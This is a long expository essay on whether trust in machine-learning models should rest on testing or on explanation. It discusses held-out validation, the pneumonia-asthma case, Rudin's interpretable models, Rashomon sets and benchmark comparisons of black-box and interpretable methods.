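They still see uses for post hoc explanations. A developer who uses LIME to look for errors can check each suspicion against the model, so an occasional misleading explanation does little harm. For people who must rely on an explanation, they recommend adding information about how complex or how stable the model is. The lender in the loan example could tell the applicant that a debt of €15,000 would have led to approval, and add that it approves everyone who earns at least €20,000 and owes no more than €15,000. This rule has no exceptions under the formula, so the applicant could rely on it even if their income changed while they paid off the debt. For a large neural network, the lender might find it very hard to verify such a rule.

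## The argument that trust should rest on testing, not explanation

A lender that can't check whether an explanation of its neural network is true could drop the explanation and test the network instead. Some people who build machine-learning systems recommend this, including Cassie Kozyrkov, who was Google's chief decision scientist when she published the 2018 essay "Explainable AI won't deliver. Here's why."

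That year she also asked a conference audience to choose between two spaceships. According to *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?* (2023), an opinion article by Malizia and Paternò, the first ship has never flown but comes with exact equations for how it works. Nobody knows how the second flies, but it has passed many tests and flown successfully for years. Most people would probably board the second. But the choice is somewhat artificial, because engineers who have the equations for a ship also test it.

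Kozyrkov has since compared testing a model to examining a student. HR Magazine's *Cassie Kozyrkov* reports her advice to "trust nothing, test everything". A teacher finds out whether a student has learned calculus by setting exam questions, not by looking inside the student's brain. The questions must be new, because students can memorise old ones and computers have very good memories. At a London conference in 2019, covered by VentureBeat, she said that testers should therefore use real, relevant data that the system has never seen, and that if the system works on that data, "then it works".

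In its general form, the argument has five premises:

1. People use machine learning for problems where nobody can write down the rule.
2. An accurate model of such a problem will often be too complicated to follow.
3. An explanation short enough to understand leaves out much of what the model did.
4. People's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too, yet we rely on people because of their records.
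5. Tests on new data measure the performance we care about.

The conclusion is that trust in a model should rest on tests. The fifth premise matters most, because tests could still be poor evidence even if the other four were true.

### Rules that nobody can write

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, described the first premise in an April 2017 lecture. According to the lecture's abstract, Stevens' *Creating Software with Machine Learning* (2017), a trainer who shows the computer examples has replaced the programmer who wrote rules. This accurately describes image recognition, since no programmer could list all the patterns of pixels that could depict a dog.

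The argument applies less well to many of the decisions that regulators care about. Lenders can write a points system for scoring applicants, and many still use simple statistical models. A lender that switches to a neural network usually wants to improve predictions it can already make.

People may be able to read the rule a program learns even if nobody can write it in advance. The second premise therefore needs its own evidence, and researchers dispute it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, points out that Rudin would still have to spell out how to show that a model is accurate, so supporters of interpretable models need good tests too.

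The third premise is nearly always true of complex models, but how much an omission matters depends on what the person wants to know. Malizia and Paternò describe a heat map that was supposed to show why a system had diagnosed pneumonia. It highlighted a large part of one section of the lung, so a doctor could not tell whether the system had responded to a cloudy area, the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that the system used whatever they would have looked at themselves, so they may miss its mistakes.

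Someone who was refused a loan and wants to know whether a wrong debt figure counted against them needs much less detail. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system behaves and make more accurate decisions with it. The third premise is a good reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a model works, but it doesn't make explanations useless.

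*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) makes a more general case for the premise. It models explanation as a search for a path through networks of knowledge. The search can fail even if the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and shares the listener's aims. If that is right, people will always have to take some of what an AI system does on trust, and they will need evidence other than explanations to justify that trust.

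### People's accounts of their own decisions

Norvig defended the fourth premise in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his view that people decide first and produce an explanation when asked, and that this explanation may not be the true one. He thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them.

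His example was a refused loan. The lender tells the applicant that they had too little collateral. That might be true, or the real reason might be the colour of their skin, and the applicant can't tell which from the explanation. Someone who looks at the lender's decisions across many cases can find a bias that no single decision reveals. Norvig said explanations were good to have, but not enough without other checks.

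Peng (2017), in *The Machines Learn But We Don’t*, accepted that people explain themselves badly but raised two objections. One was that if a more understandable model can reproduce the first model's answers, people could use that model instead. This is a good objection to a simple model that imitates the black box in every case. It has less force against a method such as LIME, whose simple formula only works for applicants similar to the one being explained, so a lender couldn't use it to decide every application.

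Peng's other objection was that society has ways to hold people accountable for their decisions but hasn't agreed on who is responsible for a machine's. Those who might be responsible include the company that sells the machine, the developers and the data scientists. David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson project, had a similar concern about acting on a computer's advice. "I need an explanation. I wanted to be able to critique it," he said in Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017).

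Another difference is that people can answer follow-up questions. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* calls the human brain a black box too, but notes that a patient can question a doctor about the parts of a decision that matter to them. The doctor's first account may be a rationalisation, but the conversation can still show that the doctor forgot an allergy or misread a test, and the doctor can then change the decision.

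People's track records are also not the only reason we rely on them. US lenders, for example, must give refused applicants reasons even when a loan officer made the decision. If human explanations are unreliable, that is a reason to check them against the person's other decisions, as Norvig suggested, but it does not show that institutions can do without them.

### The comparison with medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known medical version of the argument in 2019. As *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts, he pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. *“Just” accuracy?* quotes his conclusion that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine. He thought doctors should care most about whether tests show that a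 system is accurate.

London also warned that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and that for AI models in medicine "judicious testing should be enough". One model that predicted deaths in hospital relied on signs such as a visit from a priest. A doctor who learned this might distrust the model, because a priest's visit doesn't cause death. But if the model is right nine times out of ten when it predicts death within 24 hours, the doctor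 knows enough to call the family.

Shah's example works because calling the family doesn't require knowing the cause of death. The comparison with drugs is weaker. In a randomised trial, researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others, so they can measure what difference it makes. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, past cases they kept out of its training. This shows how well the model predicts what happened to patients who received the usual care, but not what will happen when doctors act on its predictions.

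Some critics of explainable AI therefore ask for more than the usual tests, and Mayo quotes two articles from 2021 that do so. In *Science*, Babic and colleagues called for well-designed clinical trials of at least some higher-risk medical AI, to show how it performs when its intended users work with it. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Ghassemi and colleagues asked for validation in as many different populations as possible and said randomised trials should be the standard for AI, as they are for drugs. Mayo agrees where such trials are feasible but notes that their use is very restricted.

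### What a test on new data can show

Tests on held-out data have advantages over explanations. Anyone with the data can repeat the tests, and a tester can calculate how uncertain the result is. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen new cases wrong, its true error rate is probably between about 3.5% and 6.5%. The post hoc explanation methods that lenders use don't normally come with a comparable measure of uncertainty.

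Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose Kozyrkov's second spaceship has made 100 flights without an accident. If each flight has the same chance p of an accident, the probability of that record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3%. A perfect record over 100 flights is therefore compatible with an accident rate of one flight in 34. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 flights without an accident.

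Kozyrkov herself warned of this danger. She said that a "C" student is in some ways less dangerous than an "A+" student, because people expect the "C" student to make mistakes and prepare for them. People who have never seen the "A+" student make a mistake may assume it can't happen, until there is a catastrophe. She therefore wanted safety nets as well as tests. In one of her examples, a smart lock mistook the Batman on a homeowner's T-shirt for an unfamiliar face and refused to let him in, but he could still enter a PIN.

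The calculation for the 1,000 cases also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. The statistician Leo Breiman stated this assumption in 2001, when he urged his colleagues to judge models by how well they predict. Mayo cites the econometrician Aris Spanos's objection that this approach relies on the assumption without testing it. A credit model that did well on held-out data from a period of low unemployment may do badly in a recession, and its developer could not have learned this from the tests.

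A success rate also depends on which cases it covers. Mayo discusses whether a patient would prefer a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations or a surgeon who succeeds in 80%, a question that supporters of prediction like to ask. The surgeon may have had the most difficult patients. Suppose the surgeon succeeds in 96% of easy operations and 76% of hard ones, and the machine in 93% and 63%. If 80% of the surgeon's operations are hard and only 10% of the machine's are, the surgeon's overall rate is 80% and the machine's is 90%, although the surgeon is better at both kinds of operation.

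Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the fullest defence of testing and tries to deal with these problems by defining trust more precisely. A user first writes a "trust contract", which specifies the kind of cases the model will face (D), the tasks it must do (T) and a standard of success (S). How far the user should trust model f is then

P(S(f, T, D) = 1 | B)

This is the probability that the model meets the standard, given B, all the evidence about its behaviour. With plenty of cases from D, a tester can estimate the model's performance directly. Otherwise, the tester has to infer it from results on other data.

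Shen concludes that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. People already trust aircraft collision systems and electrocardiogram machines without understanding them. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop. But Shen acknowledges that interpretability can require much less data, and that it works better when people haven't fully specified what they want from a model. That makes "sufficient" seem too strong, because someone who can run a model at will may still not think to test the behaviour that matters.

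Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to make validation a central requirement. They propose tests before and after a system goes into use, independent auditors, human fallback procedures and liability for failures. Repeated testing would help when the data change, but some people will already have received bad decisions by the time a test finds a problem. Financial supervisors have been considering a similar approach, which would let a firm use a model that is hard to explain if the firm adds enough safeguards.

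The two legal scholars argue that validation is more practical and often cheaper than explanation, but they don't measure the costs of either. They also say that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and that developers should invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable. They leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known case against relying on test results comes from a US project in the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model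 assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

Another program in the project learned written rules from the same data. It was less accurate, but people could read what it had learned. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's 2017 account, reports that when the researchers asked the doctors about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's.

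A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had kept such patients alive. Testing the model on held-out data would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had also received intensive care. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma died after intensive care, and 20% would have died at home. A model that predicts 5% will match the test data. If someone corrects the prediction to 20%, which is the risk the hospital needs to know, the model will score worse.

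The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have removed it, for example by leaving asthma out of the data and retraining the networks. They still decided not to try the networks on patients, because they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, and a network might have recommended sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight.

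The fear of other hidden patterns was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. Doctors can find such a pattern in the model's curves and redraw the relevant curve.

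London replied that the original prediction was correct if the aim was to find out who would die under standard care. He thought the example showed that developers should test a system for the exact decision it will support and use it for nothing else. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, saying in a set of slides that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

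London's advice would be difficult to follow here. To test the model for admission decisions, researchers would have to find out what happens to asthma patients who stay at home, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. The doctors recognised the problem without an experiment because they could read the rule.

A tester could also have found the asthma pattern without examining the neural network's internals, by running it twice on the same patient, once with asthma and once without. The case is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on held-out accuracy than against testing in Shen's wider sense. Checking all 46 inputs this way would be easy, but there are 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and someone with medical knowledge would have to judge whether each result made sense.

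Such a test is close to a post hoc explanation, since LIME and SHAP also run the model on altered cases. Mayo suggests developing explanation tools to look for faults in a model and to help people contest its decisions. An explanation used this way doesn't need to persuade anyone that the model is right.

### The person asking about one decision

Even an excellent test result is little help in judging whether a particular refusal was right. Suppose a lender's model decides 950 of 1,000 applications correctly and refuses 100 people. If 30 of the 50 errors are refusals, then 30% of the refused applicants should have got a loan, even though the model is 95% accurate. Someone refused because of a wrong debt figure could not discover the mistake from either percentage.

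The lender wouldn't normally know the 30% figure either. It finds out whether the people it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have. As in the pneumonia data, earlier decisions determine which outcomes appear in the records. The lender could collect some of the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to accept the losses.

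Shen's argument mainly covers people who use AI as a tool and can run it as often as they like. Shen treats a company's use of AI on someone else as a separate problem, because the company may have conflicting interests. The refused applicant is in this second position and usually can't run the model even once. A regulator could run it on their behalf and compare many decisions, as Norvig suggested, but the applicant still wouldn't know why they were refused.

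People can also object to the basis of a decision even if it is accurate on average. When the pandemic prevented school exams in England in 2020, an algorithm helped set students' grades, partly from their schools' past results. This favoured students from private schools and wealthy areas. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* uses the protests that followed to argue that understanding a biased system does little to create trust without testing and accountability. That is true, but students could make such a precise complaint because they knew their schools' results counted. A strong student at a weak school would have had the same complaint even if the grades had been accurate on average.

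*“Just” accuracy?* replies to London on similar grounds, arguing that when an AI system helps to allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires an explanation as well as accuracy. Shah thinks testing is enough for many medical tools, but he says the law should require a causal explanation for automated decisions that deny people loans, bail, housing or job interviews, to ensure that those decisions are fair.

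Members of the public seem to make a similar distinction. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that two citizens' juries valued accuracy over explanation more strongly in healthcare than in recruitment and criminal justice. It concludes that a universal right to an explanation might not match what people want. But the choice of witnesses may have influenced this result. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney when they considered healthcare, but for recruitment and criminal justice they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, not from people the decisions would affect.

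## Whether explainable models are less accurate

The case for relying on tests rests on the assumption that accurate models are often too complicated to follow. If that is wrong, a lender could get good test results and faithful explanations from the same model. People who say that explainability reduces accuracy may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is very different.

### Three claims about the trade-off

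The first claim is mathematical: restricting the form of a model can never improve its best possible fit to a given set of data. If a class of simple models F₁ is part of a larger class F₂, then

lowest error in F₁ ≥ lowest error in F₂

because anyone searching F₂ can also choose the best simple model. This is true, but it doesn't say how large the difference is.

In the loan example, the model gave scores of 50, 30, 60 and 20 to the four combinations of income and debt. A points score has to give income the same effect at both levels of debt, so it can't match all four. The closest one by squared error gives 55 for average debt and 25 for high debt, whatever the income. It differs from the model by 5 points in every case. But the lender approves anyone who scores at least 40, so the points score leads to the same four decisions.

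A theoretical paper by Agarwal proves that every simple classifier can be replaced by a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The improvement may be tiny, though, and a developer with limited data may not find the better model.

The second claim is that restricting a model's form makes it less accurate on new cases. This does not follow from the first claim, because a flexible model can learn chance patterns in its training data that a simpler one cannot represent. Most of the disagreement is about this second claim, which only measurement can settle.

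The third claim, that adding a post hoc explanation lowers accuracy, is false. LIME and SHAP examine a finished model without changing its outputs. They take computing time, but a firm loses accuracy only if it changes the model to make it easier to explain or uses the explanation in place of the model.

### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman's essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) did much to establish the trade-off among statisticians. It describes one culture that assumes a fairly simple equation for how the world produced the data and estimates its parameters. The other culture, which Breiman recommended, looks for whatever formula predicts best. He thought the second culture's accuracy made its models harder to understand, and he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy "Occam". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

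Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was comparing extremes. His simple models were mostly linear ones, in which each extra year of age changes the prediction by the same amount. The risk that someone will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, so a linear model cannot fit it accurately. His trees came from CART, a 1984 program that picks one split at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. The B he gave trees was fair for CART, but better programs can now find more accurate trees of the same size.

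In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and their results support Rudin on linear models. Linear models were among the worst at predicting a quantity, while additive models with curves were among the best. Most methods performed about equally well at choosing between two classes. Someone who compares a neural network only with linear regression could therefore greatly overestimate how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

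### Rudin's case against black boxes

By the time DARPA drew its chart of performance against explainability, many researchers took the trade-off between the two for granted. Rudin (2018) attacked this assumption in the best-known paper on the subject, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin called the chart fictional and asked whether it was fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. For decisions such as bail and parole, Rudin wanted developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes.

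Part of the argument is about faithfulness. Like Peng, Rudin notes that an explanation matching a black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody can be sure that a given case isn't in the other 10%. A closest counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes only one change and can be exactly right about it.

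Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, and not use race at all.

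Complicated models are also easy to misuse. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is. A judge who could read the model would see that and know to consider the crime's seriousness separately.

Rudin blames part of the problem on business models. A company can charge for every prediction from a secret model, but not for a short list of rules that anyone can copy, and it usually doesn't suffer when a prediction is wrong. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, as a milder alternative to banning black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The Financial Stability Institute similarly suggests that firms justify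 a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones.

Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computing and more of an analyst's time, and that many organisations lack people with the skills to build them. But the extra work can improve accuracy. In New York City, Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in manholes from electrical records that went back to the 19th century. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. However, power engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly, an advantage that a benchmark with fixed data can't measure.

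### Models that a person can read

The simplest interpretable models are lists of rules. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
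4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS learned this list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can prove that most of them are not the best without testing them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Other programs do the same for sparse decision trees, meaning trees with few branches.

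The following points score, which Rudin and Berk Ustun created with a program called RiskSLIM, predicts arrest within three years of release from prison:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two prior arrests | +1 |
| A higher number of prior arrests, above a second threshold | +1 |
| Prior arrests for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

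A second table converts the total into a risk:

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a man is 22 when he leaves prison and has two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance. He gets one point for the arrests and one for his age, so his predicted risk is 73.1%. At 30 he would have had one point and a risk of 50%, and at 45 a total of zero points and a risk of 26.9%. If one of the arrests belongs to someone else with the same name, he can work out that the mistake raised his predicted risk from 50% to 73.1%. He doesn't need LIME or SHAP for this, and he doesn't have to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

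The numbers in the second table come from the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − total))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. RiskSLIM chooses the points from the whole numbers between −10 and 10 and, like CORELS, charges a price for every fact it uses. With only ten candidate facts, there are already almost 17 trillion possible scores. Doctors have designed hundreds of points scores by hand, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months on a single one before using the program.

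A generalised additive model is more flexible because it uses a curve for each input. The curve for age can fall steeply at first and then flatten, which neither a linear model nor a score with two age groups can represent well. An additive model still can't represent the interaction between income and debt in the loan example unless the developer adds a term for that pair.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

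Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. He used it to argue against statisticians who thought their equation had revealed how the world works, since another equation might have fitted just as well. Rudin uses it to argue against Breiman's claim that accurate models have to be complex. If there are a great many accurate models, some of them are probably simple.

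Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make this argument precise. They define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the class of models under consideration, L is the average error on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a small margin. If the best tree misclassifies 10% of cases and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

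They begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If a share r of all models is good, the probability that none of m simple models is good is roughly

(1 − r)ᵐ

With r at 1% and 526 simple models, this is about 0.5%. The same confidence would take 104 simple models if r were 5%, but more than 5,000 if r were 0.1%.

In practice, simple models are not a random sample, so a more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the good models as a region filled with balls that don't overlap. Each ball contains at least one simple model. A larger region has room for more balls, so it must contain more simple models.

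The conditions can fail. If an outcome depends on a complicated interaction that no simple model approximates, a developer could have thousands of good models and no simple one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. In the theorem, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class, and a person might still find it unreadable. The theorem is a good reason to look for a readable model, but a lender can't assume there is one.

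*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data as a quick way to guess whether the search is worthwhile. If boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

Rudin's later paper argues that noise makes the set large. Data are noisy if two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Two borrowers may have the same income and debts, but one loses a job a year later. No model can predict that from the records, so the best models all make similar numbers of errors. Noise also makes flexible models learn chance patterns in the training data, so developers have to restrict them anyway. Recognising objects is different, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and a more complex model can keep improving until it is nearly always right.

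A large Rashomon set also means that two equally accurate models can disagree about the same applicant, who might cite the disagreement in an appeal.

### Credit and criminal justice

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in explainable machine learning. It told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on the competition's data. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article from the business school INSEAD, mentions a simple model of loan defaults that was just under 1% less accurate than a comparable black box.

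These results make it hard to argue that credit scoring always needs a black box. It may still need one in some cases, since a lender with more detailed data could find a larger gap. Even a 1% gap may be worth a lot of money to a bank with millions of customers.

Rudin's main example from criminal justice is the short rule list for Broward County, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good evidence that courts don't need to buy a secret score with more than 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence that interpretable models can match complex ones, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Rudin also cites studies that are better evidence of this. In these, interpretable and standard machine-learning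 methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

### The 70% claim

The figure business readers are most likely to see comes from an article by Candelon and others. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) summarises the article as showing that on nearly 100 datasets, a more explainable model could be used 70% of the time without sacrificing accuracy. INSEAD Knowledge repeats the claim for "almost 70 percent" of datasets.

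The underlying study compared the best black box with the best simple model on 90 datasets, and the black box did better on 69% of them. So simple models can't have been equally accurate in 70% of cases. The study does support the more modest claim that using a simple model led to a small loss of accuracy on most datasets and a very large one on a few.

The test was also strict, because the simple models could have at most seven rules, leaves or coefficients and included no generalised additive models. Looser limits would probably have reduced the gap, but would have made the models harder to read. The gap tended to be smaller when more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, which seems to fit what Rudin's theory predicts about noise. The gap was larger when no straight line could separate the two classes well.

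### Public policy

The size of the gap can also depend on how the evaluator measures accuracy. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, trained models for two public policy tasks. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. In both cases, the researchers assumed there was only enough money to help or inspect the top 25%.

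They therefore measured precision as well as ordinary accuracy. Precision here is the share of correct predictions among the 25% of cases that the model ranked highest:

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (black box) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (black box) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
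| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

For students, logistic regression was practically as good on both accuracy and precision as XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. For houses, logistic regression was only one percentage point less accurate than XGBoost, but the best interpretable model was 7 points behind on precision. If assessors inspected a quarter of the houses, they would choose correctly about 380 more times with XGBoost.

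A law based on Rudin's proposed ban would have to specify which performance measure counts and how large a difference is acceptable. A regulator comparing accuracy might decide that logistic regression performs as well as XGBoost and ban XGBoost, even though XGBoost is clearly better on precision, which matters more to an office with too few assessors.

### Recent benchmarks

Newer interpretable methods have narrowed the gap on some tables of data. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network that is meant to be interpretable and compares it with other models on seven datasets. The scores are macro F1, which combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1:

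- Compared with the better of logistic regression and a decision tree, the best black box was ahead by between 0.015 and 0.19.
- Compared with the new network, it was ahead by at most 0.064, and on one dataset the new network was very slightly better.
- On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and beat a random forest, a black box, which scored 0.657.

In the last result, the more restricted model did better on new data. The spread in the first comparison matters just as much, because it makes averages across datasets a poor guide to any single decision. A lender that chooses a readable model could lose almost no accuracy on one task and a great deal on another.

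*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts with a large network already trained to make predictions from tables. It replaces the last step with a weighted comparison between the new case and past cases, so a user can see how much each past case counted. On 55 datasets, the three versions of this method averaged 82.79% to 82.88% accuracy, compared with 82.91% for a version with an ordinary last step. The strongest version of the original system, which combines several predictions, reached 83.33%.

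The model loses very little accuracy, but only a tiny part of it becomes readable. A loan officer could see that the model compared an applicant with three people who defaulted, but not why it rated them as similar, because the network still computes the similarity.

Another reason to be careful with all of these numbers is that researchers often test methods they invented themselves. Rudin points out that journals and conferences prefer papers with large improvements, so researchers have little reason to make the older methods they compare against perform as well as they can. This would make complex models look better than they are. People who develop interpretable models have the opposite incentive. Billa and colleagues had no method of their own to promote, but they compared interpretable methods only with each other. They also found that methods designed to produce especially small models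 took much longer to train.

### Images, sound and language

The accuracy gap is small mostly for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of prior arrests. Rudin limits the claim to such data and accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in image recognition. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for facial recognition, self-driving cars, image-based diagnosis and tools such as ChatGPT.

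People do much of the work of finding useful features for a credit table when they decide what to record. A single pixel in an image means almost nothing, so a points score for pixels would be useless even if it were short. An image model has to find edges, shapes and objects itself, and the layers that do this make it both accurate and hard to interpret. The same is true of models for sound recordings and for text in which a word's meaning depends on the words around it.

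In response, Rudin's group made part of the network interpretable by adding a layer to image classifiers that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, the network finds a head, a throat and feathers that resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures, and adds up the similarities. Unlike a saliency map, these similarities are what the network uses to reach its answer. Networks with this layer have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. However, they have the same weakness as the weighted comparison of loan applicants, because a viewer can see that the network matched two heads but not which features of the heads it matched.

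### Readable models that nobody understands

A model in a readable form can still be too large to understand as a whole. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to a depth of six because deeper ones are hard to interpret, but a tree of that depth can still have 64 endpoints. Similarly, a reader could check the addition in a points score with 200 items without being able to understand the whole score.

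Even fairly small interpretable models may be no easier to understand than black boxes. Bell and colleagues showed their models to people who worked in education or property, 168 for each task. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model. They tried to predict the model's output for a student or house and to name its most important input. On average, they did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. Many of those who saw a decision tree chose the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

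The participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and the question about the most important input confused some of them. A validator at a bank has weeks to study a model and is trained to do it. The experiment is still a serious problem for the assumption that whoever uses an interpretable model will understand it.

Refused applicants may need to understand much less than the whole model. Rudin describes a lender whose model consists of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each with one or two conditions. One ground might be a recent missed payment together with a high share of accounts in arrears. If that ground applies to an applicant, the lender can state it in a sentence that is exactly true whatever the other grounds are. A supervisor judging whether the whole model is sensible would still have to read every ground.

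## Whether explanations help people judge and decide

A loan officer can have a faithful explanation of a model, or a model short enough to read, and still make worse decisions than without it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers run experiments in which only some participants see them. These experiments measure four different effects:

- understanding, or whether people can predict the model's output for a new case;
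- trust, or how much confidence people say they have in the model;
- reliance, or whether people follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong;
- decision quality, or whether people decide better with the model than without it.

An explanation can have any of these effects without the others. In one DARPA study, radiologists became good at predicting an algorithm's answer but were less good at predicting the patient's condition.

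### Why more trust is not enough

Trust is the easiest of the four to measure, because a questionnaire is enough. But more trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before.

Suppose a lender's model gives the right recommendation in 80 of 100 cases, and a loan officer follows 70% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. The officer then gets 62 cases right. With explanations, the officer follows 90% of both and gets 74 cases right, but catches only two of the model's 20 mistakes instead of six. Following every recommendation would have produced 80 correct decisions.

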